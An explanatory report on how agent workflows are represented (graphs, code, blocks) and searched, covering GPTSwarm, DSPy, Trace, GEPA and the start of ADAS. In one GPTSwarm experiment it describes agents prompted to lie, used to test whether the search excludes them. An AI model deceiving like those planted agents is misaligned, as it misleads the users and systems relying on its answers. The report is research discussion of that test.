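# Code, graphs and reusable blocks as representations in automated agent design

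## How agent workflows are written down and searched

An agent workflow is a procedure that combines calls to a language model with tool calls and ordinary computation to do a task. For example, a workflow for repairing software might fetch the relevant files, prompt a model for an edit, run the tests, and prompt it again if a test fails. The model that a workflow calls is its executor. The harness is all the code around the executor. It controls the executor's prompts, tools, memory, checks and order of steps.

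People still design agent workflows mostly by hand. Automated agent design replaces part of this work with a search, in which a program generates candidate workflows, runs each one on sample tasks and keeps the one that scores best. Often a second language model, the meta-agent, proposes or revises the workflows that the executor runs. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Madžar and Mekterović, 2026) classifies thirty-three such methods from 2022 to 2026, ranging from some that only reword a prompt to others that rewrite an agent's whole program.

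Most searches represent agent workflows as graphs, program code or assemblies of ready-made blocks. In a graph, each step is a node, and an edge from one node to another means that the first passes its output or control to the second. A code representation is an executable program, usually in Python, with branches, loops and function calls. A block is a unit with a fixed interface, such as "take a majority vote", that the search can add to a workflow without having to invent it. Papers also call blocks operators, modules, components or primitives. These forms can be combined, since a block can be a node in a graph or a function that a program calls. InfoQ's *The Evolution of Agentic Harnesses* describes how practising engineers have moved from linear chains of prompts to graphs and, more recently, to harnesses that execute code.

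### The search problem

A search needs a set of permitted workflows and a way of scoring them. Call the set S, the design space, and the score G. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFLOW*, describe a workflow W as a collection of model calls, each with its own model, prompt, output format and temperature (a setting for randomness), together with the edges that govern their order. The goal is then the workflow in S with the highest score:

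$$W^* = \underset{W \in S}{\arg\max}\; G(W)$$

A search can't try every candidate in S to find W*, because S is usually infinite and each trial costs money. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the automated design of neural networks, includes a limit on time or computation in its definition of the search problem, and the definition for agent design needs a limit too. Let the search budget B be the number of candidates the search may evaluate, or the money or tokens it may spend. The search returns the best workflow it found within B, which may be much worse than W*.

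B is small in practice. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) report in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that evaluating one candidate typically costs 1 to 10 dollars, and they estimate that a published run costing 300 dollars tested about 50 candidates. The score is also only an estimate. Researchers compute it on a validation set, a group of tasks kept separate from the final test set, which often has about 100 questions, including repeats. For the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Gideoni and colleagues calculate that each question would need more than 60 repetitions to reduce the standard deviation of a workflow's accuracy to half a percentage point. A search can therefore fail because it never generates a good workflow, or because it generates one but ranks it below a worse one that scored higher by chance.

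Some methods also count the cost of running the finished workflow. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) write the objective as task quality minus λ times execution cost, where λ is the quality gain needed to justify each extra dollar. This cost recurs every time the workflow is used, whereas the budget B is spent once, before the workflow is first used.

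The choice of representation affects this problem through S. It determines which workflows a search can represent (expressiveness) and influences how good a workflow the search can be expected to find within B (optimisability).

### One workflow in three forms

Consider a workflow for a mathematics question. It draws three answers from the executor and returns any answer that at least two of them share. If all three differ, it starts a debate, in which three fresh calls each read the current answers and give a revised one, and the debate goes on until two agree. In Python:

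```python
def solve(question):
    answers = [ask(question) for _ in range(3)]
    while majority(answers) is None:
        answers = [revise(question, answers) for _ in answers]
    return majority(answers)
```

Here `ask` and `revise` call the executor with different prompts, and `majority` is ordinary code that returns the shared answer, or nothing if there is none. The loop takes two lines, but it may never end, so a careful programmer would limit the number of rounds.

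The usual graph for this purpose is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG: nodes joined by one-way edges, with no path leading back to its start. That last condition rules out the arrow that the example needs, from a failed vote back to another round of debate. The designer has to unroll the loop instead, which means drawing a separate copy of the debate for every round that might occur. Each copy has three revising nodes and one voting node, so a graph that allows five rounds needs 24 nodes, and a question that would have needed a sixth round gets no agreed answer. A plain DAG also has no way to skip a step. All five rounds run for every question, and the workflow makes 18 model calls even when the first three answers agree. (A designer could hide the whole loop inside one node that runs a Python function, but a search that only rearranges nodes would then have no access to the loop.)

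When workflows are built from blocks, the library limits which ones a search can find. A workflow that draws three answers and then debates until two agree is just two blocks in sequence if the library has a block for each step, and a search could find it in a few tries. If the debate block always runs two rounds, the search can only produce a two-round debate. If the library has no debate block and no way to build one, the search can't find the workflow however long it runs. AFlow avoids some of these limits by joining its blocks with ordinary code.

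The same workflow can be written in different file formats, so the format matters less than the structures that the representation's rules permit. *ComfyBench* (2024) shows one image-generation workflow as a flow graph, as JSON (a text format for structured data), as a list of elements and as code. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) does something similar with a step schema, a graph, a state machine and code. Commercial and open-source tools also differ in format. LangGraph users write Python and Flowise users draw in a visual editor that saves JSON, but according to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) both produce the same kind of fixed graph. A Python file may therefore be only a way of drawing a graph. The format does still affect how often a model writes something that runs. *FlowMind* (2026) sums up earlier work as a choice between code, which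 is expressive but has to be syntactically correct, and templates, which more often yield a valid workflow but leave less room to vary it.

### Conditional edges, cycles and state machines

Few systems in use stick to the plain DAG. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built an agent for open mathematical problems in which an author model writes a proof, a critic model criticizes it, and the author model revises it. They found plain DAGs too limited because which calls to make may depend on earlier outputs. For example, their agent consults a council of other models only when the author model requests it. They therefore attached conditions to edges, so that a node runs only if its parents' outputs satisfy the condition. In the voting example, the edge from a vote to the next round of debate would carry the condition "no majority", and an easy question would again take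 three calls.

Schmitt and colleagues unroll the loop between author and critic. Their software lets a designer draw a repeat block with a maximum number of rounds, then executes the block as a finite graph. In the last of their preliminary runs, they raised the maximum from 10 rounds to 200, so the 24-hour time limit became the effective stopping rule.

Other tools allow the backward arrow itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that LangGraph permits cycles. *Agentproof* (2026), which describes a method for checking workflows before they run, sorts edges into direct, conditional, parallel and loop edges. A finite state machine organises the whole workflow around such returns. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, one or more final states, and a rule that uses the current state and the latest result to pick the next state.

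*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) uses a language model to design finite state machines. Each state has an agent with an instruction, a list of other agents that will receive its output, and a verifier, which is a separate model call that compares the output with conditions written in plain language. If a condition holds, the workflow moves to the matching state, which may be an earlier one. For example, if a tester finds that a feature is missing, the work can go back to the programmer's state. If no condition holds, the workflow stays in the same state and the agent tries again with feedback. Simpler workflows are special cases of this design, such as a linear pipeline, where each state has one way out, and a debate, where the only return is from the last state to the first.

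MetaAgent also limits the number of transitions, and a run that exceeds the limit counts as a failure. With such a limit, one could in principle unroll the machine into a finite DAG with conditional edges, as Schmitt and colleagues do with their repeat blocks. Cycles therefore add less expressiveness than they seem to for workflows with a step limit, but they make the written form shorter and easier to change. For example, a search can reword the debate prompt in the Python version by editing one function, whereas in the unrolled five-round graph it has to make the same edit at all 15 revising nodes, unless they share their settings.

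A basic DAG can express parallel execution, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues write in the AFlow paper when explaining why they chose code. They say that graphs need complex extensions beyond basic DAGs "to naturally express parallel execution and conditional logic", and they name Petri nets and BPMN, two older notations for concurrent and business processes. But no path connects the three draws in the example, so a scheduler can start them together, as the ProofCouncil software does with independent nodes. *PowerDAG* (2026), on a system for analysing electricity grids, states the underlying principle that two steps with no dependency path between them can run in either order. The five-line Python program, by contrast, makes its three calls one after another until somebody adds a concurrency library. A narrower version of the claim would be correct, because a node in an ordinary DAG waits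 for all its parents, so "carry on as soon as two of the three have answered" does need an extra rule.

The remark is more accurate about conditional logic, though a condition on an edge is a much smaller extension than a Petri net. Researchers on scientific computing had settled most of this before language-model agents existed. *A Taxonomy of Workflow Management Systems for Grid Computing* lists sequence, parallelism and choice among the patterns of DAG workflows, and says non-DAG workflows add iteration. According to *A Survey and Annotated Bibliography of Workflow Scheduling in Computing Infrastructures* (2020), most systems in that field left out iteration to avoid the complexity of loops.

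Some designers of agent searches also exclude cycles on purpose. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) presents a search called SWORD that accepts only DAGs of two to eight agents, drawn from eight fixed roles, with one entry and one exit. The paper gives two reasons: agents then cannot overwrite each other's intermediate results, and the prediction error can be traced to particular agents without ambiguity. The second reason concerns credit assignment, which means working out which part of a workflow caused its success or failure. An acyclic structure surely helps with this, since each node runs at most once and has a single output to inspect. But "without ambiguity" seems too strong, because where two branches merge, the error may have come from either.

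### Template, realised graph and trace

The Python program allows any number of debate rounds, but each question uses a specific number. Yue and colleagues distinguish three things that are often all called a "workflow". The template is the reusable specification of the nodes, the edges, settings such as prompts and models, the policy that decides what runs next, and any changes the system may make to itself. The realised graph is the structure used for one input. The execution trace records the state, action, resulting observation and cost at each step of that run.

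In the example, the program is the template. If the executor answers 12, 12 and 15, the realised graph consists of three draws and a vote, and the trace holds the three answers and the tokens they consumed. A harder question that needs two rounds of debate has a realised graph with nine model calls. This graph has no cycle, although the template does, because the second round is a new set of calls. *PowerDAG* follows the same convention by giving each repeated tool call its own node. *Agentproof* uses "trace" more narrowly, to mean the path of nodes that a run follows through the graph. That path is enough to check whether an approval step always comes before a payment, but it leaves out what each call produced.

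This distinction determines what a method searches for. Many methods look for one template and then apply it to every input. Yue and colleagues call these methods static, even if the template contains a branch such as "if retrieval fails, retry once", because the designer or the search wrote that branch in advance. Dynamic methods choose or revise part of the structure for each input, so their lasting product may be a workflow generator or a set of permitted edits rather than a single workflow. The distinction also affects scoring. G for a template is an average over many traces, which vary from run to run because the executor's answers vary, but the evidence about which node went wrong is in the individual traces.

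### Why a larger design space can give a worse result

Suppose that design space S₁ lies entirely inside S₂. S₁ might hold the chains that one can build from six blocks, and S₂ all Python programs, including those that call the blocks. Every workflow in S₁ is also in S₂, so the best workflow in S₂ is at least as good as the best in S₁:

$$\max_{W \in S_2} G(W) \;\geq\; \max_{W \in S_1} G(W)$$

This holds for any score and any pair of nested spaces. But it concerns the best workflow that exists, and a search returns only the best one it finds within B. If most of the additional workflows in S₂ are bad, they take up evaluations that a search of S₁ would have spent on better candidates.

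Independent random draws show the size of the effect. If a fraction p of the candidates is good, the probability that at least one of n draws is good is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the chance p that a single draw is a good workflow is 10%, the probability of getting at least one good workflow in 30 draws is 96%. If p is 1%, that probability falls to 26%, and reaching 96% would take about 315 draws. At 1 to 10 dollars per evaluation, 30 draws cost 30 to 300 dollars, and 315 draws cost 315 to 3,150 dollars.

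A larger search space can contain a better workflow and still give worse results on a small budget. Suppose ordinary workflows score 70, one in ten workflows in the small space S₁ scores 80, and one in a hundred in the large space S₂ scores 90. Assume also that workflows scoring 80 are too rare in S₂ to matter and that the scores contain no noise. After 30 draws, the expected best score is 79.6 in S₁ and 75.2 in S₂. S₂ pulls ahead only from the 69th draw, so which representation is better depends on the search budget. Madžar and Mekterović see the same tension across the whole field and order its methods from prompts to unrestricted code, with expressiveness rising and searchability falling along the way.

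Neural architecture search faced this issue earlier, and researchers there could test the argument by drawing networks at random. Its early methods searched over whole networks, which took enormous amounts of computation. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched only for a small cell, which they then stacked many times in a fixed outline. The computation fell from 800 graphics processors running for 28 days to 500 running for 4 days, which they estimated as a sevenfold gain in efficiency. Random search did only slightly worse than their trained controller, which they took as a sign that the space itself was well designed. White and colleagues give the rule of thumb that k random evaluations will on average reach the top 100/k percent of a space, or about the top 3% for 30 draws, though how good that is depends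 on what the space contains. They also note that cell-based spaces make highly novel networks hard to find. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) enlarged a space from about 10²¹ to 10²⁸ networks. The best of 250 random draws fell from 75.6% to 74.8% accuracy on a standard image test, although both spaces contained a known network that reached 76.2%. A stronger search method, which trains all the candidates together as parts of one large network, scored 76.3% in the smaller space and 76.4% in the larger, so the loss came from the weak search as much as from the size of the space.

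A language model used as a meta-agent writes programs like those in its training data, rather than drawing uniformly from all possible programs, almost none of which would run. For this reason, Madžar and Mekterović say that the real search space is the model's prior over code, meaning the programs it is inclined to write, and not the set of all programs. The p in the formula is then the probability that the model writes a good workflow, which has no fixed relation to the share of good workflows in S. Moving from blocks to code may leave p almost unchanged if the meta-agent keeps writing the familiar patterns that the blocks already covered. The larger space then does little harm or good, because the model rarely writes the workflows that code adds. The move could even raise p if the model writes Python well but makes mistakes in an unfamiliar block notation. *ComfyBench* gives compatibility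 with models' coding skill as one reason for preferring code.

The prompt also changes p. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, a system that improves programs by having language models rewrite them, to pack 26 circles into a square. The system reached its best previously published bound in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are very few, but the design space was the same in all of them.

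A meta-agent's proposals are also not independent when it reads its earlier attempts before making the next. This feedback should help, because the model can drop what failed, but it can also lead to many small variations on one idea, so that 30 proposals contain far fewer distinct ones. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that discarding near-duplicates before evaluation substantially improved results on circle packing. It is unclear how much the feedback helps overall. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method a budget of 20 dollars per problem on nine mathematical problems, and a baseline that sampled programs independently from a language model matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A slightly more elaborate baseline, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat it on six.

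The inequality between the two ceilings still holds, as does the warning that a search may not get near the higher one. But without evidence about p, we cannot infer that a larger space is harder for a language model to search. One of the nine problems shows how that inference can fail. The task was to lower a bound in an uncertainty inequality, and every method lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise, and every method reached 0.3482 with the same 20-dollar budget.

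## GPTSwarm and DSPy: tuning a structure that people have laid out

Some searches keep the design space small by having people supply the parts of a workflow. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing agents and searches for the best connections between them. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the connections as the programmer wrote them and searches for better prompts.

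### How GPTSwarm searches over connections

A node in GPTSwarm performs one operation, such as a model call or a web search. An agent is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) of nodes with one output node. A swarm is a larger DAG, made by adding edges from nodes in one agent to nodes in another. GPTSwarm runs each node after its predecessors and gives it the original question and its predecessors' outputs. A final node combines the agents' answers, for example by majority vote.

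People choose the nodes and the edges inside each agent, and the search decides only which edges to add between agents. With d possible edges there are up to 2ᵈ graphs, less those that contain a cycle. Zhuge and colleagues don't search these graphs one by one. They give each possible edge i a probability θᵢ and adjust the probabilities. To sample a graph, the program goes through the possible edges in turn, skips any that would close a cycle, and includes each of the others with its probability. If D_θ is the resulting distribution over graphs and u(G) is the score of graph G, the objective is the highest expected score:

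$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}\left[u(G)\right]$$

The score depends on text that models produce, so it has no usable derivative. REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning, avoids the need for one. It samples M graphs, runs them, and estimates the gradient from their measured scores û and the probability p_θ of drawing each graph:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}[u(G)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \hat{u}(G_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_k)$$

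Consider four single-node agents A, B, C and D in a fixed order, so that information flows only from earlier agents to later ones. There are six possible edges: A→B, A→C, A→D, B→C, B→D and C→D. No combination of them contains a cycle, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 graphs. Writing eᵢ = 1 if graph G includes edge i and 0 if not, six numbers give the probability of every graph:

$$p_\theta(G) = \prod_{i=1}^{6} \theta_i^{\,e_i}\,(1-\theta_i)^{1-e_i}$$

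If all six probabilities are 0.5, each graph has probability 1/64. If the search raises A→B, B→C and C→D to 0.9 and lowers the rest to 0.1, the chain A→B→C→D has probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and the other 63 graphs share the remainder. An arbitrary distribution over 64 graphs would need 63 numbers. Six probabilities cannot express a rule such as "either A→D or B→D but never both", because each edge is included independently of the others. They can still reach the highest possible expected score, which comes from always choosing the best graph, because setting each probability to 0 or 1 can specify any single graph.

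The update is simpler if each probability θᵢ is stored as an unrestricted number wᵢ, its logit, with θᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−wᵢ)). The derivative of log p_θ(G) with respect to wᵢ is then eᵢ − θᵢ. Suppose all the probabilities are 0.5 and the program samples four graphs, two of which answer correctly and score 1 while the others score 0. If both correct graphs contain C→D, the gradient for that edge's logit is (0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25, and a learning rate of 0.4 raises the edge's probability from 0.5 to about 0.525. If only one of the correct graphs contains A→C, the two contributions cancel and that edge stays at 0.5. The method relies on many small steps because four graphs provide very little evidence.

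### What the edge search achieved

In one experiment, Zhuge and colleagues combined three agents that answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with three that were prompted to lie, and decided the answer by majority vote. The search had 36 possible edges to set, which matches 30 between agents (one in each direction for 15 pairs) plus one from each agent to the vote. It ran for 200 iterations, sampling four graphs in each and testing each graph on one question with GPT-4-Turbo. On 153 separate questions, the optimised swarm scored 83.0%, about the same as one honest agent working alone.

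Zhuge and colleagues think the swarm did no better than a single agent because the honest agents had identical prompts. The test therefore had a known target, and it shows that the search can recover a sensible structure from noisy scores, but not that it can find a better one than a person would draw. When they used seven agents with assigned roles, such as botanist or pilot, the optimised swarm beat the single agent by 2.1% (±1.1).

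GPTSwarm's search cost 5.32 dollars, compared with 105.93 for DyLAN, an earlier method that scores agents and drops the weakest. DyLAN reached 83.7%, ahead of GPTSwarm by the equivalent of one question in 153. A debate among all six agents, with nothing removed, scored 57.5%. GPTSwarm spent less than a cent per candidate, while searches that evaluate each candidate carefully typically spend 1 to 10 dollars. It spent so little because it pools evidence about each edge across 800 different runs instead of measuring any one graph well.

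A second experiment used small crosswords and three agents built on published methods: a tree search, an agent that revises its answer after criticism, and a chain of reasoning steps. Each possible edge began with a probability of 10%. After ten iterations of 20 graphs each, accuracy with GPT-3.5-Turbo had risen from 0.465 to 0.575. The learned graphs also had more edges, so Zhuge and colleagues compared them with random graphs of the same average density, which scored 0.510. They conclude that the choice of edges mattered, not just the number. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference of 0.065 between the learned and random graphs is about one standard error and the experiment used the same 20 puzzles for both optimisation and evaluation.

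Zhuge and colleagues optimise prompts separately, with the edges held fixed. They keep a history of each node's inputs and outputs and improve its prompt assuming the other prompts stay the same. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, they tuned the prompts of an agent that writes a program, runs the tests given in the problem, and rewrites the program if it fails. After every four problems, the optimiser tried adding successful examples to a node's prompt and kept whichever set of examples, old or new, solved more of the node's last ten inputs. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.88. On the crosswords, adding examples after the edge search raised accuracy again, from 0.575 to 0.668.

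*Multi-Agent Design* (2025) compares GPTSwarm with MASS, a method that tunes both prompts and connections. On tasks that both studies used, graph optimisation did more to save computation, by removing connections from a fully connected graph, than to improve answers. Prompt optimisation accounted for more of the improvement, and MASS scored 8% higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 6% higher on HumanEval. When the agents are already reasonable, it may therefore be better to optimise prompts than connections.

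### DSPy: a program with tunable prompts

DSPy treats prompts as the main thing to optimise. A programmer writes a short signature, such as "question -> answer", to declare what each model call should take in and return, and chooses a module to carry it out. One module asks for the answer directly, another asks for reasoning first, and another lets the model use tools. The programmer connects the modules with ordinary Python, including loops and conditions. An optimiser takes this program, some training examples and a metric, and returns the same program with different prompts.

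The simplest optimiser runs the program on training questions and records the inputs and outputs of every module. If the final answer passes the metric, the optimiser turns each module's part of the record into a demonstration, a worked example for that module's prompt. A second stage tries different selections of demonstrations and keeps the one that scores best on validation questions. People only have to supply correct final answers, because the successful runs provide examples of the intermediate steps. Khattab and colleagues report that the process takes a few thousand runs of the program and finishes within minutes or tens of minutes.

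The DSPy paper tests the system on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 200 training questions. A program that asked GPT-3.5 to reason before answering scored 72.4% on the test set with reasoning examples written by people. It scored 72.9% with demonstrations that the optimiser collected automatically, without seeing the human examples.

DSPy does allow one kind of change to the structure, in which an optimiser makes several copies of a program with different demonstrations, runs them in parallel and takes a majority vote. This raised the 72.9% to 81.6%. But a person specifies this change in advance, rather than the optimiser discovering it. Later DSPy optimisers continued to change the text rather than the structure. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), MIPROv2 searches jointly over instructions and demonstrations, using a statistical model to predict which combinations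 are worth trying.

### Why a stable structure helps credit assignment

When the same parts appear in every run, evidence about each part accumulates. The four-agent case makes this exact. Because the sampler includes each edge independently, the expected score is a weighted average of the score with edge i and the score without it, with weights θᵢ and 1 − θᵢ. Its derivative is the difference between the two:

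$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[u]}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}[u \mid e_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid e_i = 0]$$

Each edge gets credit for how much better the workflow performs, on average, when the edge is present. REINFORCE estimates this for all six edges from the same runs. If every candidate were a newly written program, there would be no fixed edges to track from one run to the next, and the search would have only one score per program.

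An edge's credit is an average over the other edges, weighted by their current probabilities, so the search can remove edges that help only in combination. Suppose the workflow scores 0.5 with neither B→D nor C→D, 0.4 with one of them, and 0.9 with both. If each edge starts with a probability of 0.5, the expected score is 0.65 with B→D and 0.45 without it, so both edges become more likely. If each starts at 0.1, the expected score is 0.45 with B→D and 0.49 without it, so the search removes both edges and settles on the worse structure.

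In DSPy, the fixed module serves the same purpose as the fixed edge. A program that writes a search query and then an answer has a query module in every run, so a query from a successful run can serve as an example for the next. The credit is coarse because a correct final answer gives credit to every step, including a poor query that happened to do no harm. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) states the general problem for a DAG in which prompts are inputs to fixed functions. The task is to adjust the prompts, given how each node's value depends on its predecessors. All of these methods require someone to choose suitable functions and dependencies first.

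### What tuning cannot add

A method that tunes a given structure cannot add a step that the structure lacks. Yue and colleagues argue that better prompts alone cannot supply missing validation, conditional routing or intermediate decomposition, and that pruning cannot introduce a verifier that was never in the full graph. GPTSwarm also fixes each sampled DAG before running it, so its edge search cannot produce a loop such as "debate until two agents agree". A DSPy program can contain such a loop, but only if the programmer wrote it.

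DSPy's results on HotPotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles, show the limit. One program searched once, using the original question as the query. Another wrote a query, read the results, and wrote a second. The figures below are for GPT-3.5 on development questions, first with randomly chosen examples in the prompts and then with optimised ones.

| Program | Prompts | Needed passages found | Correct answers |
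|---|---|---|---|
| One search | Random examples | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| One search | Optimised | 36.0% | 42.3% |
| Two searches | Random examples | 38.3% | 36.9% |
| Two searches | Optimised | 47.0% | 48.7% |

Optimisation helped the one-search program make better use of the passages it had, but could not help it find more, because no prompt in that program affects the search. Adding a query-writing step gave the optimiser a search-related prompt to improve. It still could not change the number of searches, which the programmer had set to two, even for questions that needed a third.

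The limit is less strict for steps that fit inside one model call. One of the GSM8K programs asked for an answer with no reasoning step, and GPT-3.5 scored 25.2% on the test set. After two rounds of optimisation it scored 61.7%. Khattab and colleagues found that the demonstrations in the new prompts let the model reason inside the answer field, which the metric allowed because it checked only the final number. The optimiser had in effect added a reasoning step without changing the program. It could not have added a search or a test run this way, since those need code outside the model.

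### Trace: recording a graph while code runs

Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024) argue in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* that a workflow can be ordinary Python and still provide a graph for credit assignment. In their library, Trace, a programmer marks the values and functions to record and says which of them the optimiser may change, such as prompts, settings or the source code of a function. As the program runs, Trace records which results were used to produce others. This record is the realised graph of that run, so it has no cycles even if the code has loops.

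After a run, Trace takes feedback on the output, which can be a score, an error message or advice in words, and extracts the part of the graph that connects the output to the adjustable parts. Its optimiser, OptoPrime, presents this to a language model as a short, code-like report with the value at each step, and asks for improved prompts or functions. In the earlier workflow, which draws three answers and debates until two agree, a question that needs two rounds leads to six revision calls, and the record links them all to the one prompt they share. If the correct answer was present at the start but disappeared in the first round, a model reading the record could notice this and reword the prompt.

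Cheng and colleagues tested whether the execution record matters by hiding it from the optimiser. In one experiment, the optimiser wrote Python code to control a simulated robot arm that had to reach, push or pick up objects. It revised the code after each ten-step attempt, and the researchers tested the code from ten new starting positions. Without the record, success rates fell significantly and became less stable. This is fairly direct evidence that a graph recovered from running code can help an optimiser decide what to change.

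They also started from a DSPy program for Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and compared Trace with one of DSPy's optimisers. With reasoning prompts, Trace reached 78.6% and DSPy's optimiser 71.6%. DSPy's optimiser could change only the prompt template, while Trace could also rewrite the functions that built the prompt and extracted the answer. The scoring required a correct format as well as a correct answer, so some of the gain may have come from better extraction code. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the larger design space.

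Trace overcomes the objection only in part. It can rewrite functions, so it can add a condition or a loop that the original program didn't have. But it records everything inside a marked function as one operation. If a programmer puts the whole debate loop inside a function so that the optimiser can change it, the individual rounds disappear from the graph. If the programmer marks smaller functions instead, the rounds stay visible, but the optimiser can't change the loop around them.

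GPTSwarm and OptoPrime also assign credit differently. GPTSwarm estimates an edge's average effect from many runs, whereas OptoPrime relies on a language model's judgement about what went wrong, often in a single run. That judgement can use far more information than a score, but it can be wrong, and it is harder to make for long runs. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the feedback needed to find an improvement grows at least in proportion to the number of nodes, and note that the model's context window limits the size of problem OptoPrime can handle.

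### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Prompt tuning in fixed programs has continued to improve, mostly by adopting the idea of having a language model read traces of the program's runs. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) keeps the control flow fixed and changes one module's prompt at a time. A language model reads that module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the score and any textual feedback, and proposes a new prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt if it does better on a small batch of tasks. It then picks the next version to build on by sampling from those that are best on at least one validation task, so the search doesn't use its whole budget refining a single early success.

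On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 56.3 for Trace. Agrawal and colleagues treat Trace's optimiser, OptoPrime, as a prompt optimiser in this comparison, so the result has little bearing on whether editing code helps. In the experiments with a smaller model, GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 program runs per benchmark, mostly for validation rather than for learning what to change.

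A fixed structure does not prevent overfitting. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to an agent for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and 195 after the second, mostly with lessons about particular tasks, and the first optimized version transferred badly to new ones. A variant that could also edit the agent's code produced no valid candidate in the first phase. These results come from a single setup.

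Other researchers have extended learned connections. The survey by Yue and colleagues describes MaAS, which makes the distribution over workflows depend on the query, and Maestro, which alternates between editing the graph and tuning its nodes. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents explicit graphs that change over time as a basis for whole agent systems, but finds that lasting evolution of such systems remains limited in practice.

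Execution traces are also used to change parts of an agent other than its prompts. *AT-AT* (2026) uses them to improve an agent's tools. A version without the full traces or an instruction to generalise did worse, but the experiment didn't remove them separately, so it doesn't show how much the traces contributed.

*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), which Trace's three creators later wrote with other researchers, examines why these methods remain uncommon. It cites a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design, including simple help with prompts. Nie, Daull and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in choices engineers make before the search starts, such as how much of a trace to show the optimiser. On eight Atari games, longer traces gave better programs in four and worse ones in the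 other four. When they optimised an agent for command-line tasks from one starting program, showing half of each trace gave a score of 0.80 and showing all of it gave 0.40. Each score came from only 15 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but it counts against the assumption that showing more of the trace always improves credit assignment.

The starting layout that people supply matters too. Nie and colleagues had an optimiser write programs for two prediction contests, starting from either one large function or several smaller ones with equivalent instructions. In a contest about passengers on a fictional spaceship, the best program from the divided layout beat 86.6% of human submissions, and the best from the single function beat 72.7%. In a contest about house prices, the single function did better, beating 75.6% of submissions compared with 54.6% for the divided layout. These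 figures are for the best of five runs, and the average accuracies on the spaceship task were almost identical, at 79.65% for the divided layout and 79.69% for the single function. Dividing a program into named parts gives an optimiser more places to assign credit, but it did not reliably produce a better program in these runs.

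## ADAS: searching over whole agents written as code

GPTSwarm, DSPy and Trace start from a workflow that a person has at least partly laid out. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) leaves more of the design to a language model. This model, the meta-agent, writes each candidate workflow as a new Python function and can choose new prompts, steps and control flow each time. ADAS now stands for the whole research area, but many later papers also use it for this paper's search method, which Hu and colleagues call Meta Agent Search. They use "agent" for what this report calls a workflow.

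### The case for code

Python is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation a computer can perform, given enough time and memory. This means any possible workflow can be written as a Python program. A search over prompts can't change the order of steps, and GPTSwarm's edge search can't create a new kind of node, but a search over programs could in theory do both.

Hu and colleagues also give practical reasons for searching over code. The search can build on existing code, such as the retrieval and search tools in the open-source framework LangChain. People can read the resulting programs, which helps with debugging and safety. And language models have been trained on a great deal of code, so a meta-agent can use knowledge of programming that it would lack for a custom graph notation.

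For a search with a small budget, the argument from programming skill matters more than the one from Turing completeness, because it concerns how often the meta-agent writes something good. The paper doesn't test the programming argument directly, because Hu and colleagues did not run the same search over graphs. They compared their method with only one other automated method, OPRO, a prompt optimiser that differs in both its search algorithm and its design space.

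### How Meta Agent Search works

Hu and colleagues give the meta-agent a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles calls to the executor. A program creates a module by specifying its output fields and, optionally, a role and a temperature. The framework then assembles the prompt, requests a reply in JSON and labels each piece of the reply with its source, so that the output of one call can be passed directly to another. The meta-agent writes a single function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer.

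The function below is a shortened version of an example in the paper. It implements Self-Refine, a hand-designed method in which a model criticises its answer and tries again.

```python
def forward(self, taskInfo):
    solver = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver')
    critic = FM_Module(['feedback', 'correct'], 'Critic')
    notes = [taskInfo]
    thinking, answer = solver(notes, 'Reason, then answer.')
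    for i in range(5):
        feedback, correct = critic([taskInfo, thinking, answer],
            'Find mistakes. Put True in "correct" if there are none.')
        if correct.content == 'True':
            break
        notes += [thinking, answer, feedback]
        thinking, answer = solver(notes, 'Use the feedback to improve.')
    return answer
```

This workflow makes two model calls if the critic approves the first answer, and eleven if it never approves.

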